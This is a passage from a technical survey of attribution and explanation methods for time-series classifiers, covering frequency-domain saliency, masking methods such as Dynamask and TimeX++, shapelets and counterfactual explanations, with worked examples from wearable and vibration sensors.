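An attention weight determines how much of one token's value another token receives, but it doesn't reflect the size of that value. If we treat values as single numbers, a token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 adds 0.5. The weights are never negative, so they cannot mark evidence against a class. They are also the same for every class, so they cannot show why the network chose "running" over "walking".

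After the first layer, each token also contains information from other tokens, so a high weight on a token in layer 8 no longer refers only to the four readings that token started from. An analyst would also have to combine the 72 tables of weights that the transformer described earlier produces for each window. Attention weights can still help an engineer see how information moves within a layer. For attributions, integrated gradients applied to the whole transformer are better because they take the values and all later layers into account.

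### Why a map over time says little about a rhythm

All the attribution methods above produce a map over time, which works well for a single event such as a fall. It works badly for a steady vibration, and a simple calculation shows why. Take one channel with $N$ readings of a vibration at a single frequency,

$$x_n = a\cos(\omega n+\varphi),$$

where $a$ is the amplitude, $\omega$ is the frequency and $\varphi$ is the phase, which sets where in its cycle the vibration starts. Suppose the model's output is simply the amplitude at this frequency. If the window holds a whole number of cycles, the gradient for reading $n$ is $\frac{2}{N}\cos(\omega n+\varphi)$, and gradient times input gives

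$$\frac{2a}{N}\cos^2(\omega n+\varphi).$$

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores, because this gradient stays the same when the signal is scaled down. The scores are high at every peak and trough and fall to zero in between. For a walking rhythm with five cycles in a window of 128 readings, the map has ten bumps of about the same height, and no single reading gets more than 1.6% of the total. The map is correct, but it shows an engineer only the outline of the signal. A model that measured something quite different about the same vibration could produce a very similar map.

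In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026) demonstrate the problem on a network they built by hand, so that they knew exactly how it works. The network separates slow oscillations of around 1 Hz from faster ones of around 4 Hz with two filters, one passing frequencies below 2.5 Hz and the other passing those above. Integrated gradients over time highlighted points at regular intervals, which did not reveal the filters. When they calculated the scores over frequency instead, only the 1 Hz or the 4 Hz component received a score.

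### Moving the explanation to another domain

The network in this example takes readings over time and knows nothing about frequencies. To explain it in terms of frequency, we can place a fixed calculation in front of it. Let $T$ be a transform that turns the readings $x$ into frequencies $z=T(x)$, and let $T^{-1}$ be the inverse transform, which turns them back into readings. The combined model

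$$g(z) = F\big(T^{-1}(z)\big)$$

takes frequencies as input and gives exactly the same output as the original, since $g(T(x)) = F(x)$. Any of the attribution methods for inputs can now explain $g$, and nobody has to retrain the network. Rezaei and Liu describe this procedure for transforms in general.

For the Fourier transform, the inverse builds the signal of one channel from oscillations:

$$x_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_k\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}+\varphi_k\Big).$$

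Here $r_k$ and $\varphi_k$ are the amplitude and phase of frequency $k$, and $k=0$ stands for the constant level of the signal. By the chain rule, gradient times input for the amplitude $r_k$ is

$$R_k = r_k\frac{\partial g}{\partial r_k} = \frac{r_k}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}+\varphi_k\Big)\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_n}.$$

The sum collects the small effects of all the peaks and troughs into one number. For the vibration above, the whole score $a$ falls on a single frequency. (The formula splits it equally between $k$ and its mirror image $N-k$, which describe the same oscillation.)

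DFT-LRP, the method of Vielhaben and colleagues, applies the same idea to LRP. It first calculates the relevance $R_n$ of every reading and then passes it through one more layer, the inverse Fourier transform. The result has the same form as the formula above, with $R_n/x_n$ in place of the gradient:

$$R_k = \frac{r_k}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}+\varphi_k\Big)\frac{R_n}{x_n}.$$

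The total relevance over all frequencies equals the total over all time steps. Vielhaben and colleagues print a minus sign before the phase in their combined formula, but their separate formulas for the two parts of each Fourier coefficient give the plus sign used here. Readings close to zero again make the division unstable, and a small constant in the denominator prevents this.

A map over frequency has the opposite weakness to a map over time. A sudden jolt contains nearly all frequencies, so its relevance scatters over the whole frequency axis, and the map does not show when the jolt happened. The short-time Fourier transform is a compromise that calculates the frequencies in each short piece of the signal separately. Shorter pieces locate events better but blur the frequencies. The wearable's full window can separate frequencies 0.39 Hz apart, but pieces of 32 readings can only separate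 those 1.56 Hz apart, which is too coarse to tell a slow walk from a brisk one.

Other transforms suit other signals. Rezaei and Liu suggest replacing each reading with its difference from the previous one. Zero then means "no change", which often represents the absence of activity in movement data better than an average reading does.

### Frequency maps of voices and heartbeats

Vielhaben and colleagues first tested DFT-LRP on artificial signals, training a small network to detect combinations of four frequencies. On average, 94% of the positive relevance fell on the correct frequencies when noise was low, and 80% when it was strong. For the plain gradient, the shares were only 51% and 46%. Integrated gradients and gradient times input matched LRP exactly when they used the same Fourier layer, because the small network was almost linear. With the short-time transform, the low-noise share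 fell to 80% for pieces half as long as the signal and to 36% for pieces a tenth as long.

The spoken-digit demonstration by Peter and colleagues, in which the relevance fell on the basic pitch of each speaker's voice, covered only two recordings. Vielhaben and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in 3,000 recordings of different digits, half of them by women, so it is not an accident of the two examples. Their network identified the speaker's sex correctly in 92% of recordings. The most relevant frequencies were 99–156 Hz for men and 182–255 Hz for women, which largely match the typical pitch of male and female voices. The network also used multiples of these frequencies, which are a normal part of a voice.

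Maps over frequency can also expose a network that relies on the wrong evidence. Vielhaben and colleagues added noise to all training recordings of the digit zero and to no others. The network then labelled 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever digit the speaker said. In the map over time, the only sign of this was some relevance at the beginning and end of the recording, where nobody speaks. In the map over frequency, the relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz, far from the frequencies of the voice. A fault detector could learn a similar shortcut if all the recordings of damaged pumps came from one noisy building.

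Vielhaben and colleagues found another suspicious pattern in a network that classifies heartbeats. For 44.3% of the test samples, the highest relevance fell on frequency zero, which is the average level of the signal. Cardiologists look at the shape and timing of the waves, so they conclude that the network uses a shortcut. This is plausible, but they had padded each heartbeat to a fixed length, so the average may carry some real information about how long the beat lasted. For the wearable, relevance at frequency zero would often be a good sign, since the constant pull of gravity shows how the device is oriented when a person sits or stands.

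Engineers can apply DFT-LRP to several channels one at a time, but the results, like other saliency maps, do not show whether the network relies on the channels in combination.

### Heart rate, seizures and forecasts

Cross-domain Integrated Gradients, the method of Kechris and colleagues, applies integrated gradients to the combined model $g$ for any transform that is invertible and has gradients. The Fourier transform produces complex numbers $z_k = p_k + iq_k$, so the method treats the real part $p_k$ and the imaginary part $q_k$ as two inputs and adds their scores:

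$$\mathrm{IG}_k = \int_0^1\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial p_k}(p_k-p'_k)+\frac{\partial g}{\partial q_k}(q_k-q'_k)\right]d\alpha,$$

with the gradients taken along the straight path from the baseline $z'$ to $z$. The scores still add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. For the Fourier transform, Kechris and colleagues show that the result is equivalent to calculating integrated gradients over time and then converting them as Vielhaben and colleagues do. The new method mainly adds a single framework for many transforms, which they tried on three tasks.

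Estimating heart rate from an optical sensor on the wrist is the task closest to consumer IoT devices. A clean signal contains the heart's frequency and a weaker component at twice that frequency, but arm movements add other frequencies. In one window, where the network's estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, the attribution scores were concentrated at the two heart components. In another, where the error was 26.78 beats per minute, they were concentrated at frequencies unrelated to the heart. An engineer needs to know the true heart rate to make this comparison, but even without it, an estimate that depends on a typical movement frequency would be a warning sign.

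Kechris and colleagues checked these maps by removing the highest-scored 3% of the input and measuring how much the estimate changed, averaged over 15 people.

| What they removed | Change in estimated heart rate (beats per minute) |
|---|---|
| Highest-scored frequencies | 66.39 |
| Highest-scored time steps | 10.13 |
| Random frequencies | 8.53 |

The difference between removing the highest-scored frequencies and removing random ones shows that the scores contain useful information. It may exaggerate how much, because most random frequencies are barely present in the signal. Removing the strongest frequencies would have been a harder comparison. The comparison with time steps is also uneven, since removing one frequency changes every reading in the window, while removing one time step changes only one.

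The seizure task uses electrodes on the scalp, each of which picks up a mixture of brain activity, muscle movement and electrical noise. Kechris and colleagues chose independent component analysis as the transform. It separates such mixtures into sources, assuming that the sources are statistically independent. In their main example, the component with most of the seizure activity got the highest score, and the components with muscle noise got almost none. Removing the highest-scored component changed the predicted probability of a seizure by 0.178 on average, compared with 0.008 for a random component. Keeping only the highest-scored component changed the probability by 0.070, compared with 0.440 for a random one. These results are more convincing than those for heart rate because they compare one component with one other component.

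Kechris and colleagues explained the forecasts of TimesFM, a pre-trained forecasting model, by splitting a series into a trend and a repeating seasonal pattern. The forecast error grew from 0.2 one step ahead to 2.14 further into the future. In the distant forecast, the part attributed to the trend differed from the true trend by 21%, while the seasonal part was off by only 5.1%. They conclude that TimesFM underestimates the trend. A map over time had mostly highlighted the last few readings, which is of little use to a developer. The series was artificial and grew exponentially, so the finding may not hold for the slower trends of real sensors.

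The split into trend and season also has a technical weakness. The inverse transform adds the two parts, so the gradient at any time step is the same for both. The scores differ only because the method multiplies this gradient by the size of each part. Rezaei and Liu noticed the same problem and corrected for it by removing each part in turn and weighting its scores by the resulting drop in the model's confidence.

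Kechris and colleagues also compared their method with TIMING using Jang and colleagues' metric. On physical activity data from wearables, the Fourier version scored 0.624 and TIMING scored 0.602 when zeros replaced the removed parts. When averages replaced them, the Fourier version fell to 0.207 and TIMING only to 0.463. Such scores do not show which domain is best, because they depend on the replacement values and because removing a frequency disturbs more of the signal than removing a reading.

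The engineer therefore still has to choose the domain. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice can produce a tidy map that misleads readers. Rezaei and Liu propose choosing automatically, for example by taking the domain in which the scores are most concentrated. Concentrated scores make the map easier to read, but they are not evidence that it is correct, since the model and its output are the same in every domain. For an unfamiliar sensor, it is safer to calculate one map over time and another over frequency, then check whether either matches what is known about the machine or the person wearing the device.

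## Attribution by masking parts of the signal

An engineer can explain a network's outputs without seeing inside it by hiding part of a window of sensor readings, running the network again and comparing the results. Most networks need a number in every position of the window, so hiding a reading means replacing it with another value. The attribution scores depend on which readings are hidden and what values replace them.

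### Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Suppose we divide a window into a set $N$ of $n$ parts, which can be single readings, stretches of time or whole channels. For any subset $S$ of $N$, let $v(S)$ be the network's output when we keep the parts in $S$ and fill the rest with replacement values. The original output is then $v(N)$.

Occlusion hides one part at a time and scores it by the drop in the output:

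$$O_i = v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

LIME hides many random combinations of parts and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. It looks for the weights $w_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_S \pi(S)\Big(v(S) - w_0 - \sum_{i\in S} w_i\Big)^2,$$

and $w_i$ becomes the score of part $i$. The factor $\pi(S)$ is larger for combinations that hide little, so the linear model fits best close to the original window.

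Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate them for machine-learning models. Imagine that all parts start out hidden and that we reveal them one by one in random order. The Shapley value of a part is the average change in the output at the moment we reveal it:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

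The fraction is the probability that exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$. The values add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the original output and the output for a fully hidden window. LIME and SHAP are closely related, since one choice of $\pi$ makes LIME's weights equal the Shapley values.

### Two sensors that detect the same vibration

Suppose a pump has two vibration sensors, and the network outputs 1 (an alarm) if either detects vibration and 0 otherwise. When both detect vibration, hiding one leaves the output at 1 because the other still triggers the alarm. Occlusion therefore gives each sensor a score of $1-1=0$, as if neither mattered.

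To compute the Shapley values, we average each sensor's contribution over the two possible orders of revealing the sensors. If we reveal the first sensor first, the output rises from 0 to 1 and the second sensor adds nothing. In the other order, the second sensor contributes the full increase. Each sensor therefore scores ½, and the two scores add up to the full output of 1.

LIME's scores depend on the weighting $\pi$. If all four combinations have equal weight, each sensor scores ½. If the combination with both sensors hidden has very little weight, nearly all the weight falls on outputs of 1, and both scores fall towards 0.

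Shapley values have a different weakness. They cannot distinguish this pump from one whose alarm requires vibration at both sensors.

| Method | Alarm if either sensor detects vibration | Alarm only if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| LIME, all combinations equal | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

The Shapley values are more useful to an engineer who wants to know what caused the alarm, while occlusion correctly shows whether the alarm would still go off if a sensor were lost. Neighbouring readings in a channel are also redundant, so it makes more sense to occlude stretches of the signal than single readings.

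### How many times the network has to run

Exact Shapley values require the output for every combination of parts, which means $2^n$ runs of the network for $n$ parts. For the wearable's six channels, that is only 64 runs, but the result shows which channels mattered but not when. Dividing each channel into four stretches makes 24 parts and 16.8 million runs, which would take more than four and a half hours at a thousand runs per second. Treating all 768 readings separately would require about $10^{231}$ runs, which no computer could handle, while occlusion would need 769.

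SHAP methods therefore use sampling. One approach reveals the parts of the signal one at a time, in random orders. For the wearable's readings, each order takes 769 runs of the model, so 100 orders take about 77,000.

Developers can also reduce the number of parts. According to Peter and colleagues, the library tsCaptum groups readings into chunks to do this. *ShapeX* divides a signal into segments that match characteristic shapes. For each segment, it considers only combinations of segments connected to it, so the number of runs per segment grows only in proportion to the number of segments. However, ShapeX was designed for a single channel.

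Masking larger parts also helps with an objection from Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021). In *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, they object that methods that treat every reading as a separate feature ignore the order of the readings. Their example is a simple trading model that recommends selling just after a price peak. Recognising a peak takes three consecutive prices, so no single price explains the recommendation.

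### What to put in place of hidden readings

None of these formulas specifies the replacement values. Choosing them is the same problem as choosing a baseline for integrated gradients. The problem is particularly clear for an accelerometer signal with gravity removed, because zeros in this signal describe a device at rest, which is evidence for standing or sitting.

In a window of standing, replacing part of the signal with zeros barely changes it, so every part gets a low score, as it did with integrated gradients. In a window of walking, replacing one second with zeros makes it look as if the person had paused. This lowers the probability of walking both by removing evidence for walking and by adding evidence for standing, and the score doesn't separate the two effects.

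Other replacements have their own problems.

| Replacement | What the network receives, with gravity removed |
|---|---|
| Zeros | A pause, often with a sudden jump at each end |
| The channel's average over the window | Nearly the same as zeros, because the average is close to zero |
| A moving average or blur | A weaker version of the movement |
| A straight line between the ends of the gap | A pause without jumps |
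| Random noise | Irregular jolts unlike normal movement |

*ShapeX* uses the straight line because zeros and averages cause abrupt changes at the edges of a segment. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a conflict between hiding the readings and keeping the signal realistic. Zeros and averages can produce signals unlike anything in the training data, and the network's output for such signals means little. A blur stays closer to the data but can preserve information about the class that masking is meant to remove.

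*Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) gives the example of a series with regular spikes and a larger one at the end. Blurring the third spike changes the series a lot, so a method may score that spike as important even though it only repeats a pattern. Enguehard would prefer to replace it with another spike. This is reasonable if only the last spike matters to the model. But a network that recognises walking may depend on the regular rhythm, and replacing one footfall with another would not hide that rhythm.

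The choice of replacement value can greatly affect test results. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, replaced the 10% of readings that an explanation ranked highest and measured how well the classifier still performed. For Dynamask, a method described below, the classifier scored 0.816 on recordings of brain activity when averages replaced the readings, but only 0.361 when zeros did. Replacing random readings left the score at about 0.94 in both cases. On activity data from wearables, Dynamask's result was almost the same with either replacement (0.778 and 0.777).

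Networks that accept missing readings, such as Fan and colleagues' network, can avoid the problem because an explanation method can mark readings as missing instead of inventing values. The pattern of gaps would still have to resemble that in the training data. For other networks, engineers can repeat the explanation with two or three different replacement values and rely only on the parts of the signal that score highly every time.

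### Learning a mask for the window

Occlusion and Shapley values score predefined parts of the signal. A learned mask instead gives every reading a number between 0 (hidden) and 1 (kept), and an optimiser adjusts these numbers to find a small set of readings that preserves the model's output.

FIT, a 2020 forerunner of the mask-based methods, does not use a mask. It scores each reading by how much that reading shifts the distribution of the model's predictions. The replacement values come from a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic readings, which is the only part of FIT that needs training.

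Dynamask, the method of Crabbé and van der Schaar, learns a mask $M$ for each window. In one version, the replacement for a reading is the average $\mu_{t,c}$ of the readings around it in the same channel, so the network receives

$$\tilde{x}_{t,c} = m_{t,c}\,x_{t,c} + (1-m_{t,c})\,\mu_{t,c}.$$

Another version uses a blur that gets stronger as $m_{t,c}$ falls. The optimiser minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_e(M) + \lambda_a\,\lVert \mathrm{sort}(M) - r_a\rVert^2 + \lambda_c\sum_{t,c}\lvert m_{t+1,c}-m_{t,c}\rvert.$$

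The first term measures how far the output moves from the original. In the second, $r_a$ is a list of zeros followed by ones, with ones making up a fraction $a$ of the list. This term pushes the mask to keep that fraction of the readings and to make each mask value close to 0 or 1. The third term penalises jumps in the mask over time. To find the smallest sufficient mask, the software tries different values of $a$ and takes the lowest that keeps the error below a threshold. The optimiser needs the network's gradients, so Dynamask, unlike occlusion, is not model-agnostic.

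Crabbé and van der Schaar first tested Dynamask on a function that adds up the squares of a few known readings among 50 time steps and 50 channels. When only a few time steps mattered, Dynamask had a recall of 0.68, compared with 0.14 for occlusion, integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values. The difference in recall overstates Dynamask's advantage. All the methods had a precision of at least 0.99, so almost everything they highlighted was informative. Recall in this test is the average score of the informative readings on a scale from 0 to 1. Squares differ widely in size, so correct contributions do too, and their average is low. Dynamask's recall is higher partly because it pushes scores towards 1.

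Their second test used an artificial series with three channels, where a hidden state determines which channel matters at each step. Dynamask's precision was 0.88, compared with 0.63 for occlusion, 0.56 for integrated gradients, 0.49 for LIME and 0.44 for FIT. Others could not reproduce this advantage. In Enguehard's version of the test, Dynamask scored 0.71 and integrated gradients 0.92. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report 0.36 for Dynamask and 0.93 for integrated gradients. On hospital records, replacing the readings that Dynamask selected changed the predicted risk of death more than replacing those selected by the other methods, but rarely enough to reverse the prediction.

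When sensors are redundant, as in the pump whose alarm needs only one of two, a mask can preserve the output by keeping one sensor and dismissing the other. Enguehard calls this search the preservation game. The opposite search, the deletion game, minimises the number of readings whose removal destroys the output, so it has to mark both sensors. Dynamask and the methods that followed it mostly use preservation, so a low score from them does not prove that a sensor carried no evidence.

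### Learning the replacement values too

Enguehard's method, known as extremal masks, trains a small recurrent network $G$ to produce the replacements. It reads the window in both directions, so it can use patterns from far away in time. The explained network receives $M\odot x + (1-M)\odot G(x)$, and the optimiser minimises

$$\lambda_1\lVert M\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert G(x)\rVert_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(F(x),\,F(M\odot x + (1-M)\odot G(x))\big).$$

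The first term keeps the mask small, and the last preserves the output. Without the second term, $G$ could copy the window, and the mask could hide everything without changing the output. In Enguehard's test, the method reached a precision of 0.885 and a recall of 0.781, compared with 0.711 and 0.763 for Dynamask. But the second term pulls the replacements towards zero, which is not a neutral value for an accelerometer with gravity removed.

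*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) reports that Dynamask and extremal masks gave scores that changed smoothly over time and rose as organ failure approached. Smooth scores are easier for doctors to read, but they are weak evidence of faithfulness because Dynamask explicitly penalises jumps.

ContraLSP (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also learns its replacements. It groups them into two clusters by similarity and pulls each replacement towards the opposite cluster, so that hidden readings resemble a different kind of sample. The rest of the objective preserves the output and limits how many readings the mask keeps, and a learned trend function makes the mask smoother. On the three-channel test, ContraLSP had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.81, slightly better than extremal masks, which had 0.87 and 0.77.

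Only a minor part of this improvement came from the new replacements. Precision fell from 0.90 to 0.88 without the rule that pulls them towards the other cluster, but to 0.77 without the trend function. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their replacements may not differ enough from the original class, because the method forms the clusters without labels.

TimeX, from 2023, deals with unrealistic signals by training a copy of the classifier to handle masked data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *TimeX++* that it trains the copy on masked windows, with noise in place of the hidden readings, until the copy's outputs match those of the original on complete windows. This requires full access to the original model, and an explanation that holds for the copy may not hold for the original. The copy could also learn to identify the class just from which readings the mask keeps,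 for example if it kept large values for one class and small ones for another.

TimeX++, the successor, leaves the classifier as it is and generates more realistic windows instead. One network proposes a mask, random noise fills the hidden readings, and a second network turns the result into a new window $\tilde{x}$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LC}}\big(F(x),F(\tilde{x})\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_M + \beta\,(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}+\mathcal{L}_{dr}).$$

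The first term keeps the classifier's output the same, and $\mathcal{L}_M$ makes the mask sparse and continuous. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ keeps the new windows close to the distribution of real data, while $\mathcal{L}_{dr}$ keeps each one close to its noise-filled version. After training, the first network produces a mask for a new window directly, whereas Dynamask must solve a new optimisation problem for each window.

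Zheng and colleagues tested the methods on heartbeat recordings whose informative parts were known, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall. TimeX++ scored 0.660, TimeX 0.472 and Dynamask 0.328. The results were less clear on activity data from wearables. There, the score measured how well the classifier performed without the 10% of readings ranked most important, so lower was better. TimeX++ did better than TimeX when averages replaced those readings (0.717 against 0.749), but worse when zeros did (0.775 against 0.754). The second network may also add evidence for the class to the new window, because its training rewards it for preserving the classifier's output. The mask would then get credit for evidence that was not in the readings it kept.

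### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods outperform TimeX++ in at least one published comparison. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) scored each method by removing the components it rated as relevant and squaring the resulting change in the model's output. TIMING (the gradient method described earlier) and StartGrad (a masking method from 2025) scored higher than TimeX++ on four of five datasets. ORTE, also from 2025, did not score higher than TimeX++ on any of them.

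Oublal and colleagues' own method, TimeSAE, beat TimeX++ on all five datasets. It replaces the mask with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each window by a few active features. The table shows the scores for activity data from wearables (higher scores are better).

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| TimeX++ | 1.58 ± 0.088 |
| TIMING | 1.65 ± 0.070 |
| StartGrad | 1.72 ± 0.087 |
| TimeSAE | 2.15 ± 0.080 |

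TIMING's lead over TimeX++ is no larger than the variation between runs. TimeSAE's lead is much clearer, but its developers designed the test around removing the kind of components that TimeSAE learns, which may favour it. CounTS, a method from 2023, still beat TimeSAE on two of the five datasets. The average ranks that Oublal and colleagues report also place TimeX++ ahead of TIMING, which is inconsistent with their scores.

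A different line of work moves the mask from readings to frequencies, which are better suited to rhythms. An early method, FreqRISE, tries many random masks, which is slow and often gives noisy results. FLEXtime learns a mask over frequency bands but cannot show when a frequency mattered. XACT, by Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, covers both time and frequency. If $g$ is the transform, the classifier receives

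$$x^M = g^{-1}\big(g(x)\odot M\big),$$

and the optimiser looks for a small, smooth mask that preserves the output. XACT also works with wavelets, which use short pieces of the signal for high frequencies and long ones for low frequencies. This eases the conflict between locating a jolt and separating a slow walk from a brisk one.

Hiding a component here means setting it to zero, which removes an oscillation from the signal. For a vibration, this is closer to "no information" than a row of zero readings, but it does not solve the problem of rest. When the wearer is standing still, the network may rely on the lack of energy at walking frequencies. XACT makes the explanation less likely to include this evidence because it penalises masks that select low-energy components, which are hard to interpret and often reflect noise.

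On artificial data, Frehr and colleagues found that XACT highlighted fewer irrelevant components than the methods they compared it with. On two real datasets, no method was best on all the criteria, which included faithfulness, simplicity and smoothness.

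## Explaining with shapes, examples and counterfactuals

With a saliency map of 768 scores, the engineer still has to work out which readings belong together. Explanations can instead use larger units, such as a characteristic shape, a whole recording, or an altered version of the window that the model labels differently.

### Shapelets

A shapelet is a short characteristic subsequence that helps to tell classes apart, such as the jolt of a footfall. To measure how well a shapelet $s$ of $L$ values matches a series $x$ of $T$ values, we slide it along the series, calculate the Euclidean distance at each position and keep the smallest one:

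$$d(s,x)=\min_{1\le t\le T-L+1}\sqrt{\sum_{l=1}^{L}(s_l-x_{t+l-1})^2}.$$

The shapelet (0, 2, 0), a single peak, can be placed at four positions in the series (1, 0, 2, 1, 0, 0).

| Starts at reading | Readings | Squared differences | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 2 | 1 + 4 + 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 4 + 1 + 0 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 + 4 + 0 | 2.24 |

The distance between the shapelet and the series is therefore 1. A classifier can use a simple rule, such as deciding that the window contains a footfall if the distance is below 1.5. The position of the best match doesn't affect the distance, so the window can start anywhere in a stride. Many programs standardise each stretch before comparing it, which preserves its shape but removes any constant level, such as the one recorded during sitting.

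The first shapelets were pieces of real recordings. Newer methods learn a shapelet's values by optimisation, so it may not look like any real signal. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020), in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, mention doubts about whether people can interpret these learned shapelets.

### Shapley values for segments

*ShapeX* uses shapelets to find the segments for which it calculates Shapley values. It first learns a small set of shapelets, which slide along the signal like convolutional filters. At each time step, a softmax turns their responses into shares that add up to one. Training encourages the shares to predict the class, each shapelet to resemble the stretch of signal it responds to most strongly, and the shapelets to differ from each other. In a new signal, a shapelet's segment consists of the time steps where its share exceeds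 a threshold.

On the heartbeat recordings with known informative parts, where TimeX++ scored 0.660 (see the previous section), ShapeX scored 0.723 and integrated gradients 0.418. A ShapeX variant that used the shapelets' shares directly as scores still reached 0.698. ShapeX learns these shares from the class labels, not from the classifier it explains, so a high score here does not prove that the classifier uses the marked parts. Adding the segments and Shapley values mainly raised recall, from 0.38 to 0.70, because the method then marked whole segments.

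Tests on artificial data revealed a weakness of the older methods. When the informative pattern was no higher than the rest of the signal, TimeX++'s score fell from 0.639 to 0.368, and ShapeX's fell from 0.811 to 0.641. This suggests that TimeX++ tends to mark extreme values, which doesn't help when the evidence is a rhythm without them. ShapeX also had the best average result on 112 real datasets, in a test that hid the lowest-scored readings and measured how well the classifier performed without them.

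Engineers have to choose the threshold and the number and length of the shapelets. If the classifier relies on something that no shapelet matches, ShapeX has no segment to attribute the prediction to.

### Replacing the signal with codes

In *EXCODER*, Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues (2026) convert the signal into a sequence of codes and train a classifier on the codes. They first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal and then reconstructs it. In one version, the network turns each stretch of 25 time steps into a vector and replaces the vector with the nearest entry in a learned list. That entry's number is the code. The wearable's window would shrink to about five codes, each covering half a second. If each code covered all six channels, a saliency map would have five scores instead of 768, but it would not show which sensor mattered.

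The codes also allow a better baseline. While training the classifier, Hahn and colleagues replace 10% or 15% of the codes with a special "unknown" code, so the classifier learns to treat that code as missing data. Explanation methods can then hide part of the signal with this code instead of zeros, which the classifier has not learned to treat as missing.

It is unclear whether the coding reduces accuracy. Hahn and colleagues state that it does not reduce classification performance, but their results table gives only scores averaged over increasing amounts of random masking. These scores combine accuracy with robustness to missing data.

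| Data | Feed-forward network: raw signal | Feed-forward network: codes | Transformer: raw signal | Transformer: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Welding | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Machine-tool vibration | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Using codes improved the transformer's results on all three datasets but worsened the feed-forward network's on two. The transformer's result on raw vibration data is suspicious. In that dataset, 96% of the examples belong to one class, and a classifier that always chose it would score about 0.49.

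The explanations became shorter, but masking tests did not show that they became more faithful. For heartbeat and welding data, masking had the largest effects on models that used the raw signal. Explanation methods agreed more closely on the codes of heartbeats and welds than on the raw signals, perhaps partly because a single score for 25 readings hides small disagreements.

Hahn and colleagues also propose a metric, similar subsequence accuracy. It takes the codes that an explanation ranks highest, finds the training examples with the same codes in the same position, and calculates the percentage that belong to the same class. If 180 of 200 such examples are walking, the result is 90%. LIME scored best on this metric. A high value shows that a pattern is typical of its class, but the classifier may still rely on something else.

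### Counterfactuals and the nearest unlike neighbour

A counterfactual is a slightly changed version of an input that gets a different output from the model. If a model raises a fault alarm for a pump, a counterfactual could show how the vibration signal would have to differ for the model not to raise it. Unlike a saliency map, it shows what the signal would have to change to, as well as where.

The standard objective dates from 2017. If $F(x')$ is the probability of the desired class, the software looks for the $x'$ that minimises

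$$\lambda\,\big(F(x')-1\big)^2 + d(x,x').$$

The first term pushes the network's prediction towards the desired class, and the second keeps the new signal close to the original. The weight $\lambda$ controls the balance. Nothing in this formula makes the result look like a real signal, and almost the same formula produces adversarial examples. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) reports that such optimisation often failed to produce plausible counterfactuals for time series.

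Native Guide, the method of Delaney and colleagues, starts from a real recording instead. It has two steps:

1. Find the nearest unlike neighbour, the training example closest to the input among those with a different class.
2. Find the most influential stretch of the signal, for instance with class activation mapping, and replace it with the neighbour's values from the same positions. Start with a short stretch and lengthen it until the network changes its answer.

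For a window of walking, the nearest unlike neighbour might be a window of climbing stairs. The method could replace half a second around one footfall with the neighbour's data, then extend the replacement until the label changes to "climbing stairs". In the worst case, it replaces the entire window and returns the neighbour itself. With more than two classes, the method also needs a target class, and *Info-CELS* (2024) takes the one with the second-highest probability.

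Delaney and colleagues argue that a good counterfactual for a time series changes one continuous stretch instead of scattered points, because people recognise shapes rather than single readings. They also say that starting from a real recording guarantees plausibility. That recording is plausible, but the counterfactual combines parts of two recordings and can jump where they meet. For a rhythmic activity like walking, the steps in the two recordings may also be out of phase.

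### Closeness, sparsity and plausibility

*What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) sorts the many later methods into six families: optimisation, neighbour-based methods, evolutionary search, generative models, segment exchange and hybrids. None is best at everything, because the goals conflict. A counterfactual should be close to the original, change few readings (sparsity) and look like real data (plausibility), but a small change to a few readings often produces an unrealistic signal.

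*Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) measured this conflict. It compared a new method that emphasises plausibility with two older ones, Glacier and M-CELS. One of its measures was plausibility, calculated using dynamic time warping, a distance that allows for stretching and shifting in time. The table shows the results for a dataset of electrocardiograms.

| Method | Label changed | Total change to the signal (lower is closer) | Warping distance (lower is more plausible) |
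|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 100% | 1.446 | 0.016 |
| Glacier | 23.3% | 0.484 | 0.064 |
| M-CELS | 97.0% | 0.245 | 0.302 |

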